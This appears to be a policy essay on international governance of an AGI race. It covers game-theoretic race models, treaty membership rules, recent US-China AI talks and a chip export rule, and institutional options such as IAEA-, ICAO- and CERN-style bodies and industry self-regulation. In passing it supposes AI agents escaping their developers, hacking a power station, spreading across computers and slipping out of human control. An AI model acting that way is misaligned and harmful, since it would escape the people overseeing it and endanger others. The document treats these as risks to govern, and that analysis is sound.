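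Neither the risk nor the rate of progress will be known in advance, so a treaty that set a launch date would almost certainly set the wrong one. Bostrom's models with safety tests lead instead to a rule under which developers launch early if the tests keep going well and wait longer if they don't. An agreement can do the same by stating which results would shorten the pause and which would extend it. It can also try to improve the two inputs that matter most, by funding alignment research during the pause and by making violations less likely. The likelihood of violations depends on which states and companies have joined.

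## Bringing rival states and companies into the agreement

A government may join a race to AGI even if it believes the race could end in catastrophe, because staying out doesn't stop its rival. The government's decision depends partly on how large it thinks the risk is.

### Why states race towards something they fear

Suppose two states can each race to build AGI or hold back, with payoffs invented for illustration. A state that races alone gains 10, and the other gets 0. If both hold back, each gains 5 from slower, safer AI. If both race, each has an even chance of winning, so each expects to gain 5. But if either state races, there is a probability *r* of a catastrophe in which both lose 20 and gain nothing. The expected payoff from racing alone is therefore 10 × (1 − *r*) − 20*r*, or 10 − 30*r*. The table shows one state's expected payoffs at two levels of risk.

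| The state's choice | *r* = 0.1, rival holds back | *r* = 0.1, rival races | *r* = 0.3, rival holds back | *r* = 0.3, rival races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 5 | −2 | 5 | −6 |
| Race | 7 | 2.5 | 1 | −2.5 |

At a risk of 0.1, the two states face a prisoner's dilemma. Racing is the better choice for each state whatever its rival does, so both race and expect 2.5 each, although they could have had 5 each if neither had raced.

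At a risk of 0.3, racing alone is worth only 1, compared with 5 for mutual restraint, so a state that trusts its rival to hold back does better by holding back too. If it expects the rival to race, it still does better by racing, at −2.5 against −6. Mutual restraint and a race are therefore both stable once each side expects them, which is called a trust dilemma. Holding back becomes the better response to a rival's restraint when the risk rises above *r* = 1/6, or about 17%, the point where 10 − 30*r* = 5.

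A treaty serves a different purpose on each side of that line. Below it, promises are useless because each state gains by breaking the deal even if the other keeps it. At *r* = 0.1 that gain is 2, so if inspectors catch half of all breaches, the penalty must be greater than 4. Above the line, the treaty mainly has to reassure each state that the other will hold back. A state should hold back if it thinks the probability that its rival will do so is above (1 − *r*) ÷ 5*r*, which is 80% when *r* is 0.2, 47% when it is 0.3 and 20% when it is 0.5. Evidence accepted by both governments that the risk is high can therefore reduce the need for penalties and inspectors, which is a good reason to start joint testing before anyone has agreed on limits.

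The evidence has to convince both sides. If one government puts the risk at 0.1 and the other at 0.3, the first will race regardless, and the second will expect this and race too, so the less worried government decides the outcome. Its rival's warnings may not persuade it, since a state that is behind has an obvious motive to exaggerate the danger.

Partial progress on alignment can make restraint harder to maintain. If researchers cut the risk from 0.3 to 0.1, a race becomes less deadly, but the payoff from racing alone rises to 7. An agreement that relied only on shared fear could therefore collapse when the research it funded started to work.

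### What the example leaves out

The two states can only choose whether to race, but real developers can also choose how carefully to race. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman (2016) modelled this choice in *Racing to the Precipice*. Each team has a skill level, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, the probability that its AI will be safe. Safety slows the team down, so the team with the highest skill minus safety wins. Enmity, *e*, measures how much a team minds losing. At *e* = 1, a rival's safe AI is as bad for the team as a disaster.

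When *n* teams with enmity *e* know nobody's skill, including their own, each chooses a safety level of *μ* ÷ (*n* × *e*), up to a maximum of 1. If *μ* and *e* are both 1, two teams choose 0.5, so the race ends in disaster half the time. With four teams, the chance of disaster is 75%. If enmity between two teams falls to 0.5, they choose full safety. Reducing hostility can therefore help even without an agreement, and a treaty that stops two more competitors from entering helps as much as one that makes the existing teams more careful.

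Their most surprising result is that the chance of disaster in the same example rises from 50% to about 67% if two hostile teams each learn their own skill, because a team that knows it is weak has to cut safety to stay in contention. Evidence about who is ahead can therefore make a race worse, even though evidence about the risk can support restraint. An international register of training runs would provide some of both. Inspectors could reduce the problem by keeping the detailed figures confidential and telling the parties only whether everyone has complied.

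Later models also account for time and further dangers. *To Regulate or Not* (The Anh Han, Luís Moniz Pereira and colleagues, 2020) models a race in which competitors copy whichever strategy has been doing well. When a team can win quickly, teams that ignore safety tend to win, although society would often be better off if they didn't. When the race is long, setbacks have time to hurt careless teams, and in some conditions strict safety rules do more harm than good by slowing useful innovation. A drafter therefore needs an estimate of how close AGI is before deciding how hard to press for restraint.

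Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman (2025) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma, because the power that makes superintelligence attractive also makes the race dangerous. The dangers they count are loss of control, war with a rival that fears defeat, and harm to democracy at home. In the two-state example, an extra expected loss of more than 2 from these dangers would remove the temptation at *r* = 0.1. Their conclusion may well be right, but governments will act on their own perception of the stakes.

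### Who should join, and in what order

A universal agreement leaves no country where a developer could escape the rules, and it gives every state that a catastrophe would affect a say in preventing one. It is also slow, and most of the states involved couldn't build AGI. If the text needs everyone's consent, the least willing government can hold out until the limits are weak enough to suit it.

The opposite approach starts with the United States and China, as Scher and colleagues' draft treaty does. Two governments can bargain faster than 190, and if both hold back, neither has the main reason it gives for racing. Other countries may reasonably suspect that the two will write rules that preserve their own lead. The agreement would also be vulnerable to disputes between them over trade or Taiwan.

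Middle powers could begin without the United States or China. The Netherlands makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and South Korea makes much of the memory, so a coalition would have bargaining power. Its members could adopt common tests, refuse to host unlicensed training and publish terms for others to join. But they can't stop the two larger states from racing, and both are already competing for their loyalty. China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly in the Global South, at a conference in Shanghai in July, Asia Times (2026) reported. If the United States forms its own group in response, there will be two coalitions, each expecting the other to show restraint first.

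#### Clauses that set a minimum membership

Under a minimum-participation clause, a treaty takes effect only once enough states, or particular states, have joined. No state is bound until its rival is too, which removes the fear of being the only one to hold back. In the example at *r* = 0.3, a state that holds back alone loses 6. The clause doesn't help if the rival joins and then cheats.

A treaty's ratification requirements can strongly affect whether and when it takes effect. The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer, needed ratification by at least 11 states that accounted for two thirds of the world's consumption of the chemicals it controlled. It took effect within 16 months. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty needs ratification by all 44 states on a list. It has been open for signature since 1996 and is still not in force. The United States and China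 are among the states that have signed but not ratified it.

For AGI, the natural measure is a share of the world's advanced AI chips. Suppose the United States has 55% of them, China 20% and everyone else 25%. The United States and the smaller states could meet even a 70% threshold without China. Only a threshold above 80% requires China, and it also gives the smaller states a collective veto, since the two leaders have only 75% between them. A drafter who thinks the agreement is worthless without both leaders should name both as required members and set a modest percentage for the rest.

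#### Benefits for members

Outsiders also get much of the benefit of an agreement, because they too are safer if members lower the risk of catastrophe. Suppose that safety is worth 2 units to a medium-sized state, and that joining would take away 1 through inspections and abandoned projects. The state gets 2 by staying out and 1 by joining. If members also get chips or model access worth 1.5, joining is worth 2.5 and the state should join.

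In *Climate Clubs*, the economist William Nordhaus (2015) argued for clubs of countries that would charge a tariff on imports from countries that did not cut their emissions. The Montreal Protocol restricted members' trade with non-members in the chemicals it controlled. An AGI club could offer its members chips, cloud computing, security help and the use of licensed models for medicine or science. It should let members use the models without giving them the model files, because a state could keep the files after leaving the club.

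A club works only if outsiders can't get the same benefits elsewhere. In November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said China was ordering few of Nvidia's H200s, the best chip it could buy under licence, because it wanted to build its own supply (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). He thought China was probably many years behind. If so, access to American chips is valuable to Beijing now but will become less so each year, and an offer of chips in return for inspections would be more persuasive in 2027 than in 2032.

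#### Paying the leader to stop

A state that is ahead has more to lose by stopping, but the original example treats the states as equals. If the likely gains from a race divide 8 to 2 instead of 5 to 5, then at *r* = 0.1 the leader expects 0.9 × 8 − 2 = 5.2 if both race, and its rival expects 0.9 × 2 − 2 = −0.2. The leader would reject restraint that gave each side 5. If the parties divided the gains from restraint 6 to 4, both would do better than in the race. The weaker state would in effect compensate the stronger one for stopping, perhaps through trade concessions or by accepting a smaller share of the permitted computing power.

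This may seem unfair, but whether it is unfair is part of the question of who should share the benefits of AGI. The arrangement also needs inspectors, because the leader could accept its 6 and then race alone for 7. Paying whoever threatens to race will also encourage more states to make the threat. Paying in yearly instalments, each after a clean inspection, makes it harder to take the money and defect.

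### What the United States and China have agreed

Trump and Xi discussed AI regulation in Beijing in May 2026. Beijing soon confirmed that the two countries, which both worry about terrorists and criminal gangs, would hold a formal dialogue on governing AI (South China Morning Post, *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms*, 2026). The talks planned for September would be the first on AI under the Trump administration (Washington Examiner, *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*, 2026, citing Reuters). The two teams held the talks shortly before Xi's visit to Washington (China Daily, *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues*, 2026).

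The main written result is the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), issued late on 25 September. Its AI passage, as quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), sets up a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" to exchange views on risks and benefits, with another exchange by November. It also records an agreement to create a channel for "SI incidents". According to the White House, both governments also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence" instead of AI. Before the summit, Chinese state media had used "AI", with China Daily describing the talks as dialogues on "AI related issues".

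The term "super intelligence" could cause trouble in a treaty because the Trump administration uses it for AI in general, including existing systems. This usage is unrelated to researchers' definitions of ASI. An American negotiator who agreed to "limits on super intelligence" might mean limits on chatbots, or might later claim to have meant a system that nobody has built.

An incident channel would be useful if, for example, an AI agent escaped from an American company and broke into a Chinese power station. Beijing might take it for an attack by the US government, and a quick call could prevent retaliation. But *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) pointed out that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. The channel also does not change what either side gains by racing. Trump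 said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026).

On 10 November Bessent went a little further, saying he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, The Straits Times reported. Of the measures under discussion, this comes closest to the shared evidence about risk that could move both governments above the one-in-six line. But he was only stating an expectation in a speech, and exchanging methods would provide less evidence than exchanging results.

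#### The chip rule

Days later, in a press release dated 15 November, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced a rule on remote access to advanced chips. BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to stop anyone from getting around existing export limits by renting computing power in a third country. The bureau filed the rule for public inspection on 16 November, and it took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026).

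The rule requires a licence to supply covered chips to a data centre anywhere that gives a company based in China, or in certain other countries, more than a set amount of computing power. The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), citing TechCrunch, equates this to about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips. At a full speed of 10^15 operations a second each, 750 chips would need about five months to reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. A Chinese company could still rent enough computing power to train a fairly large model, but the training would be slow.

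The rule also adds licence requirements for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American companies that meet reporting requirements. The Commerce Department may respond with import restrictions if a country tolerates evasion, so middle powers have less room to stay neutral.

BIS credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing the rule, so Bessent's department drafted it while he was preparing the talks. China's foreign and commerce ministries both objected, according to Global Times (2026), a Chinese state newspaper. NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* reported that the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. Washington can argue that the rule has nothing to do with safety talks, but to Beijing it probably looks like an attempt to win the race while discussing its dangers.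 The rule could still be useful in a negotiation, because the United States now has one more restriction it could relax in return for inspections.

#### The Shenzhen meeting

According to the Chinese foreign ministry's account of the meeting on 19 November, Xi called on both countries to coordinate against AI safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. The account also says that Trump called for cooperation on super intelligence, but it describes no specific safety mechanism (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). When NDTV reported that the Chinese account included pledges of greater cooperation on AI, the United States had not yet published its own.

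At the wider summit, Trump said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" that would control or stifle the technology. He called the technology "almost completely good" but said it had some bad elements and that "we have to watch it" (VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*). Xi had asked in July for shared governance rules and technical standards. Trump objected to global rules, which makes a universal treaty with American membership unlikely for now but doesn't rule out a deal between the two countries.

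On 20 November Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed on human involvement in military AI, but VOA reported that the agreement did not appear in any of the written statements released after the talks. Bessent said that people should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and that it should not be autonomous for "major military actions". A drone that picks its own target in a minor raid would break the first rule but perhaps not the second. "Involved" could also mean anything from planning an operation to pressing a button when the machine signals. More than a week later, neither government had explained how the understanding would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

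Even a strict version of the military agreement would not limit the race to AGI, because both countries could have a general approve every strike and still train stronger systems. Bessent called the agreement unrelated to competition and said in the same interview that the United States must stay ahead.

Trump's remarks afterwards were warmer than his speech. He spoke of "joint guardrails" and said that both leaders wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", though not if these destroyed trillions of dollars of value. These quotations come from a repost of an Epoch Times story, *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026), so they deserve some caution. The table sorts the claims by how firmly either government has committed to them.

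| Claim | Who made it | Form |
|---|---|---|
| A dialogue on AI | Both governments | White House fact sheet, and Beijing's confirmation in May |
| A channel for AI incidents | The White House | Written fact sheet |
| AI must stay under human control | Xi | Chinese account of the meeting |
| Exchange of testing methods | Bessent | Expectation in a speech |
| Human involvement in military decisions | Bessent | Television interview |
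| "Joint guardrails" | Trump | Remarks to reporters |

None of this limits what anyone may build, but it counters the claim that the two rivals won't discuss the subject. It also resembles the first stage that Scher and colleagues proposed, in which declarations and exchanges of information come before any limits.

The arrangement also depends heavily on Trump and Xi. According to NDTV, Trump told Xi that their countries would never have a problem while they were both in power, but Trump had only two years left in office. A formal treaty would outlast him but would need a two-thirds vote in the US Senate. American politics could also push towards stricter rules. After the Republican losses in the midterm elections, Democratic Representative Yassamin Ansari called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence, VOA reported.

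Trump and Xi were due to meet for the fourth time that year at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. Trade was likely to take up much of the meeting, since their truce was due to expire on 10 January 2027, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026). Agreeing on a definition of "incident" and a date for exchanging test results would be modest goals for the AI dialogue, and both would test whether it has any substance.

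### Whether companies should be parties

A treaty is signed by states, so it needs a way to reach the companies that build the systems. The usual solution is to make each state responsible for the companies under its authority. Under the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, a government is responsible for what its private companies do in space and must authorise and supervise them. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires members to pass criminal laws, and its inspectors visit privately owned plants.

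States have to be involved because a company's incentives can be much worse than a country's. In the two-state example, a country is tempted to race alone when the risk is below 17%. Suppose a company would collect a tenth of its country's gains but bear only a hundredth of the losses, because its owners can't lose more than they invested. Racing is then worth (1 − *r*) × 1 − 0.2*r* to the company and restraint is worth 0.5, so the company is tempted whenever the risk is below about 42%. At a risk of 30%, a government that trusts its rival would hold back, but its leading developer would want to race.

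Companies are not always more reckless than governments. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote in November that it was hard to imagine people keeping control of a superintelligence 1,000 times smarter than they are, days after Trump had called the technology almost completely good. OpenAI has paused its own training twice. But a company that stops alone may lose its customers, and rivals that agree to slow down may break competition law. A treaty can solve both problems by imposing the same limit on every company.

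Companies should arguably have a formal role short of membership, because they know things about their systems that no ministry does and can often act within hours. The International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, lets companies take part in technical work, but only states vote on its treaties. An AGI agreement could do the same and also require each large developer to sign a contract as a condition of buying chips. The contract would give inspectors access and commit the company to stop on request. It would stay in force even if a new government lost interest, although someone would still have to enforce it in court.

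The drafter then has to decide which state is responsible for each company. A firm in Singapore with a Chinese parent might train a model in Malaysia on American chips. The US chip rule is based on where a customer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters. That makes it harder to avoid the rule by using a subsidiary, but it requires data centres to find out who ultimately owns their customers, and owners can relocate. A treaty could make the country that hosts the data centre responsible for inspections, because its officials can enter the building. The parent company's country could be responsible for the executives, because its courts have jurisdiction over them. If either country is outside the agreement, the other should refuse to license the project.

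Officials can watch for signs that the agreement is failing. Developers may move their headquarters to states outside the agreement or split a project among subsidiaries that each stay below the threshold. Governments may appoint so many company employees to their delegations that the companies in effect have votes. Officials can't detect these problems by counting member states, since even an agreement with 150 members doesn't cover a developer that has moved to a state outside it.

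## Choosing the institution

Once states have agreed to join, somebody has to run the agreement. Proposals often begin with a model, such as an "IAEA for AI" or a "CERN for AI". It is safer to begin with the work, because a body that does one job well may be unable to do another. An agreement on AGI could need an institution for six jobs:

- setting standards, which takes technical knowledge and enough trust for members to adopt the results
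- licensing systems, which takes legal power over developers
- inspecting, which takes a right of entry and independence from the developer
- building systems, which takes money, chips, skilled staff and secrecy
- sharing benefits, which takes something to share and a rule for dividing it
- responding to incidents, which takes people who can act within hours

Some of these jobs conflict. The US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power. Critics complained for years that it was too easy on the industry, and in 1974 Congress split the two roles. A body that both built AGI and inspected it would have the same conflict.

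Some of the jobs also have to be done faster than others. A standard can take a year of consultation, but suppose a rogue agent has broken into 10 computers and the number doubles every six hours. An official who can act in six hours has to deal with 20 computers, while a council that needs two days to meet has to deal with 10 × 2^8 = 2,560. A slow institution therefore has to give somebody emergency powers in advance.

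### What the UN's existing bodies can decide

The UN already has two bodies for AI, but neither can license or inspect anything. One of them, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, has 40 members and published its preliminary report on 1 July 2026. The members wrote it in about a month and a half, using figures up to May, according to an automatic UN transcript of that day's *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel* (United Nations, 2026).

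The panel found that progress was accelerating. On Humanity's Last Exam, 2,500 questions that experts designed to be too hard for AI, the best score rose from 8% to 45% in 16 months. The United States had 75% of the computing power in the world's largest AI clusters and China had 15%. The panel counted more than 40 governance instruments but described them as fragmented. Developers still set their own risk thresholds, and no outsider verifies them.

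The panel makes no recommendations. When a reporter asked why it had not proposed an international body to examine models before release, co-chair Bengio said this was not its role. He argued that mixing evidence with preferences distorts the evidence, and thought this had happened to some extent when governments argued over the summaries of the UN's climate panel. Another reporter objected that 30 years ago the climate panel had also concentrated on explaining the science, that this had not worked, and that many of its experts had since begun telling governments what to do.

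The Global Dialogue on AI Governance, whose first meeting was scheduled for 6 and 7 July in Geneva, handles policy. Bengio described its mandate as finding convergence among member states. Every state has a seat, but the Dialogue is a forum for seeking agreement and can't stop a launch or enter a data centre. If the panel found a system dangerous, the Dialogue could discuss the finding, but national governments would decide what to do. Washington has already used that power. A reporter at the July briefing said it had just restored access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable 5 models after withdrawing it.

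Secretary-General Guterres repeated his September call for a framework with independent oversight at the Bridgetown Special Summit on AI Safety in Barbados on 23 November, and asked member states to develop it within a year, as reported in Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The summit did not aim at a treaty or binding rules, according to Mediafax's *Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi*. Guterres was due to leave office at the end of December, as allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) noted, so his successor would have to get the framework written.

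The UN has made more progress on sharing benefits. WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026) reports that a UN-supported network for building AI skills has 27 centres in five regions, and that Guterres has proposed a fund to go with it. Capacity for incident response is spread much less evenly. Mediafax gives a UN envoy's figures of about 500 response teams in high-income countries and six in low-income ones. Helping poorer states set up such teams would take money but would not require any great power to open its laboratories.

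### Bodies that oversee national regulators

The Millennium Project asked its survey participants about a design in which a developer first proves to an independent auditor that its system is safe and aligned. The national government then grants a licence, and a UN agency certifies that the country's licensing procedure is good enough. Authorised third parties make unannounced checks afterwards. In one version, part of the work goes to three existing organisations: the International Telecommunication Union, the World Trade Organization and the UN Development Programme.

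This design leaves legal power with the states that already have it, while giving every country a say in the standard. One participant thought the UN was the only feasible place to do this. Others called existing institutions "dangerously slow" or complained of too many agendas. A participant suggested fixed time limits for decisions when members disagree. This would help as long as a missed deadline didn't count as approval.

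Money may be as serious a problem as speed. On 1 July Guterres complained that member states do not always pay in full or on time, and that UN rules had required him to return unspent money that had never arrived. The day before, the General Assembly had changed those rules on a trial basis. If an AGI agency divided its costs as the UN's regular budget does, the United States and China would together owe about 42% of the total, and either could leave the agency short of money by paying late. Licence fees would avoid this, but if most of them came from four or five companies, the agency would depend on the companies it was supposed to check.

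Robert Trager and colleagues proposed a related scheme in 2023, in *International Governance of Civilian AI*. An International AI Organization would certify whole jurisdictions if their laws and regulators met a minimum standard. Members could ban imports of goods made with AI from uncertified jurisdictions and refuse to sell them chips. The UN agency in The Millennium Project's design could also work with governments to cut off chips and electricity to serious repeat offenders, but a trade ban puts pressure on a whole country. Certifying jurisdictions also takes fewer staff than inspecting every developer, since 40 developers in 10 countries would require 10 audits instead of 40.

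This kind of pressure has worked in aviation. In 2021 the US Federal Aviation Administration found that Mexico's aviation authority fell short of international standards, and Mexican airlines could not add flights to the United States until 2023. It is harder to imagine anyone doing the same to the United States or China. Imports would also be hard to police, because a car designed with an uncertified model looks like any other car. A regulator that supervised 99 developers well but missed one would pass almost any audit, yet that one might be building the dangerous system. The scheme covers only civilian AI, so it does not close the military gap.

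The standards that Mexico failed to meet come from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), which Regroup Playbook's *Look to the Skies* recommends as a model for AI. When more than 50 nations met in Chicago in 1944, the United States wanted an open market in the air and Britain wanted an international authority to allocate routes and regulate fares. The nations did not fully settle that dispute and left it to deals between pairs of countries, but they agreed on weather reports, air traffic control and pilots' licences. ICAO began work in April 1947 and now maintains 19 technical annexes, which national regulators apply and enforce.

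An AI version could agree on test methods and common terms for incidents, and leave export controls to smaller groups of states. It could also treat mistakes as aviation does. Aviation accident investigators work separately from the courts, so pilots and airlines can report near misses without fear of the report being used against them. Regulators still punish gross negligence and wilful misconduct.

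The comparison with aviation is weakest for the gravest risks. Aviation became safe partly by learning from crashes, but an AGI catastrophe might not leave the rest of the world intact to learn from it. A country can also refuse to let an unsafe aircraft land, but a model can harm that country while running abroad. An ICAO for AI would therefore suit failures that people can survive and study, and it could start before states agree on any limits.

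### Where the nuclear comparison holds and where it breaks

Many people who worry about those graver risks look to the International Atomic Energy Agency as a model. In September a candidate for UN Secretary-General asked for AI to be regulated like nuclear weapons (AFP, *Candidate for UN chief calls for AI regulation akin to nuclear weapons*, 2026). OpenAI's leaders have proposed an authority that could inspect systems, require audits and restrict deployment. Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, and Ahmet Üzümcü, who used to run the agency that inspects for chemical weapons, argue in *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* (2026) that states have governed global risks before, from nuclear weapons to infectious diseases.

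Under the nuclear system, a state declares its material and sites, and inspectors compare the declaration with what they find. A board of member states reviews the inspectors' reports and can refer a violation to the UN Security Council. In an AGI version, states would declare their large data centres and training runs.

The comparison holds best for the inputs. Advanced chips, like enriched uranium, are physical, scarce and made by few suppliers. For each technology, civilian and military uses share most of the same equipment. Rivals also want proof of what the other is doing, because neither would take the other's word for it.

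The comparison with nuclear safeguards fails once a model exists. Stolen plutonium leaves a shortfall in the accounts, but a thief can copy a model and leave the original in place. Vadim Kozyulin of the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy considered an IAEA for AI unlikely because the spread of the technology is so hard to control, according to Lenta.ru's *Возможность создания аналога МАГАТЭ в сфере ИИ оценили* (2026). Nuclear inspectors also have a stable threshold, since they treat 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb, while the compute needed for a given AI capability shrinks each year.

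Nuclear inspectors also have the easier task of checking whether anyone has diverted material to weapons. An AGI inspector might have to judge whether a fully declared, lawful system is safe, which nobody can yet do with high confidence.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty does not require its five recognised nuclear powers to accept inspections, although they allow some voluntarily. An AGI inspectorate that copied this exemption would miss the main developers, because the most important sites would be in two of those countries, the United States and China.

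The nuclear system also took decades to build, which is too long for a drafter who expects AGI within five years. President Eisenhower proposed the International Atomic Energy Agency in December 1953, it opened in 1957, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970. States agreed on stronger inspections only in 1997, after inspectors had found a secret programme in Iraq.

Regroup Playbook's essay concludes that nuclear-style verification of AI is nearly impossible because models can be copied. That is probably right for finished models but seems too strong for frontier training, which still takes thousands of chips in buildings that inspectors can visit. A nuclear-style agency is therefore much better suited to enforcing a halt on large training runs than to controlling how people use existing models.

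### One laboratory or a shared pool of chips

States could also build AGI together. The usual model is CERN, the European physics laboratory near Geneva, whose member states share the cost and the results. A joint laboratory would give rival states a stake in the same project, and if no other laboratory was building AGI, it could slow down for safety without a competitor getting ahead.

Founding the laboratory would not by itself secure that advantage. Bostrom (2025) points out in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* that competing companies and national projects would continue unless a binding agreement stopped them. For example, the Soviet Union and its allies built a rival to Intelsat, the intergovernmental consortium that built a global satellite network. They did so even though Intelsat gave members votes in proportion to their investment and use, and had a second chamber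 in which each country had one vote.

An AGI laboratory would have to keep its models from leaking while employing people from dozens of countries, some perhaps under diplomatic protection. CERN has never had this problem because it wants the world to read its results. At the 2025 price of about $31,000 per H100, a stock of 100,000 chips like the one behind GPT-6 Astra would cost $3.1 billion, or roughly two years of CERN's budget, before electricity and salaries. A laboratory that worked only on safety would be cheaper and could publish most of its findings, but it would need access to other people's frontier models.

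Another proposal would pool the hardware but leave development to others. The most powerful chips would go into a limited number of centres under international supervision, and every party to the treaty would have "symmetric access rights". Supervisors could then track nearly all large training runs by monitoring these centres. Survey participants objected that the centres would attract hackers, that companies would lose the profit that pays for development, and that it was already too late to collect the chips.

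Whether anyone signs could depend on what "symmetric" means. Suppose the pool has a million chips and 100 members, and the United States contributes 75% of the chips, matching its share of the largest clusters.

| Rule for dividing access | US share of the million chips |
|---|---|
| In proportion to chips contributed | 750,000 |
| In proportion to world population | About 42,000 |
| Equally among states | 10,000 |

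Under the last rule, the United States would give up almost 99% of what it contributed. Under the first, it would lose nothing, but a country with no chips would gain nothing. A compromise might let states keep their chips under supervision, as Scher and colleagues' draft treaty does for large clusters.

In a more modest proposal, the participants at Bridgetown asked governments, companies and philanthropies to give countries a basic level of computing power through shared regional pools, Xinhua reported. The pools would not take chips from anyone, so they could help a university in Barbados train its students without any superpower's consent, but would do nothing to restrain the leading developers.

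### Shareholders or an open network

Bostrom prefers to have companies develop AGI, with ownership open to investors worldwide. In the fullest version of his model, a single "AGI Corp" sells shares to people, pension funds and governments everywhere, including in rival countries, perhaps capping any one country's stake at 20%. The host government regulates the company but promises not to seize it. Placing data centres in several countries makes that promise harder to break. In another version, several such companies compete.

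The model is close to how the industry already works, so it could start at once, and it relies on property law that investors know. Bostrom also argues that it would be fairer than a national project. He puts the Gini coefficient for world share ownership at about 0.90 to 0.92, where 0 means perfect equality and 1 means one person owns everything. If only Americans owned AGI, even in equal shares, the figure would be about 0.96, because 95.8% of humanity would own nothing.

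Owning shares is different from having control, however. As an illustration, Bostrom imagines classes of shares with 1, 10 and 1,000 votes each. If the public held a billion one-vote shares and the founders held a million 1,000-vote shares, the founders would have half of the votes with 0.1% of the shares. Bostrom would like votes to be widely distributed too, but founders who hold 1,000-vote shares have little reason to give them up.

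Rival states would also worry that Washington could restrict exports of AGI Corp's best systems, which a Chinese fund with 20% of the company could not prevent. Bostrom concedes that shareholding is not enough at present to make rivals abandon their own projects and hopes only that it would make those projects less urgent. He compares his model with policies that governments might really adopt, such as an American crash programme, which would give rivals even less.

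A more troubling problem is that politicians and other influential people would own shares. Bostrom counts this as a strength because they would defend the company against seizure. But they would also lose money if a regulator halted its most profitable system. He does note that AGI could affect shareholders in ways beyond profit, and a catastrophe would also end their dividends. That restrains investors who believe the danger is real, but those who doubt it will see a halt as an expensive delay.

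The other option without a central authority is decentralised development that nobody owns. Goertzel's SingularityNET is an early example. He told The Millennium Project that AI programs on such networks find each other, pay for services in cryptocurrency and are rated for competence. General intelligence might then emerge from many parts that no company or state controls.

Supporters like that nobody could seize such a system and that others can watch open development and prepare countermeasures. But nobody could switch it off either, and participants in the same survey rated an off switch as the most important requirement. One of them wrote that "no ownership means no accountability". Another expected many free, trustworthy AGIs with little power and a few very powerful ones backed by companies or governments. Supporters reply that governments should regulate applications instead of the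 technology, but such rules come too late for a system that has already escaped.

### Companies that check themselves

The most prominent example of self-regulation is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary, one-page document. Six executives, from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia, signed it with President Trump on 29 September 2026. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, attended but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

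The companies committed themselves to four layers of control:

1. Technical staff monitor what models can do and whether they are aligned, including whether they break into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that somebody fixes the problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives both sets of reports and oversees the repairs.

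Such an arrangement can begin within weeks, and it uses the people who know the systems best. But *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes the accord's terms as telling the companies to "police yourselves". Trump called the accord "morally binding", but no court can enforce it. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the accord creates no common government-appointed auditor and sets no single method of testing. Two companies could therefore pass very different audits.

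The signatories will meet regularly to develop standards, which may later become law. That possibility is the best reply to the complaint that the accord has no force, because legislators could start from tested practice. But the arrangement also lets the largest companies write rules for their smaller rivals, who would find expensive audits much harder to afford. Small developers had already complained in August about the secrecy when major companies met officials at the White House to discuss rules for frontier models, according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026).

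In November OpenAI went further than the accord and proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities. According to UA.News' *OpenAI proposes limits for superintelligent AI*, the first limit would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. OpenAI would compare models partly by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text. A perplexity of 10 means the model's predictions are on average as uncertain as a choice among 10 equally likely pieces. Perplexity takes little compute to measure, but it measures skill at prediction, and a model given better tools could become more dangerous without any change in its perplexity.

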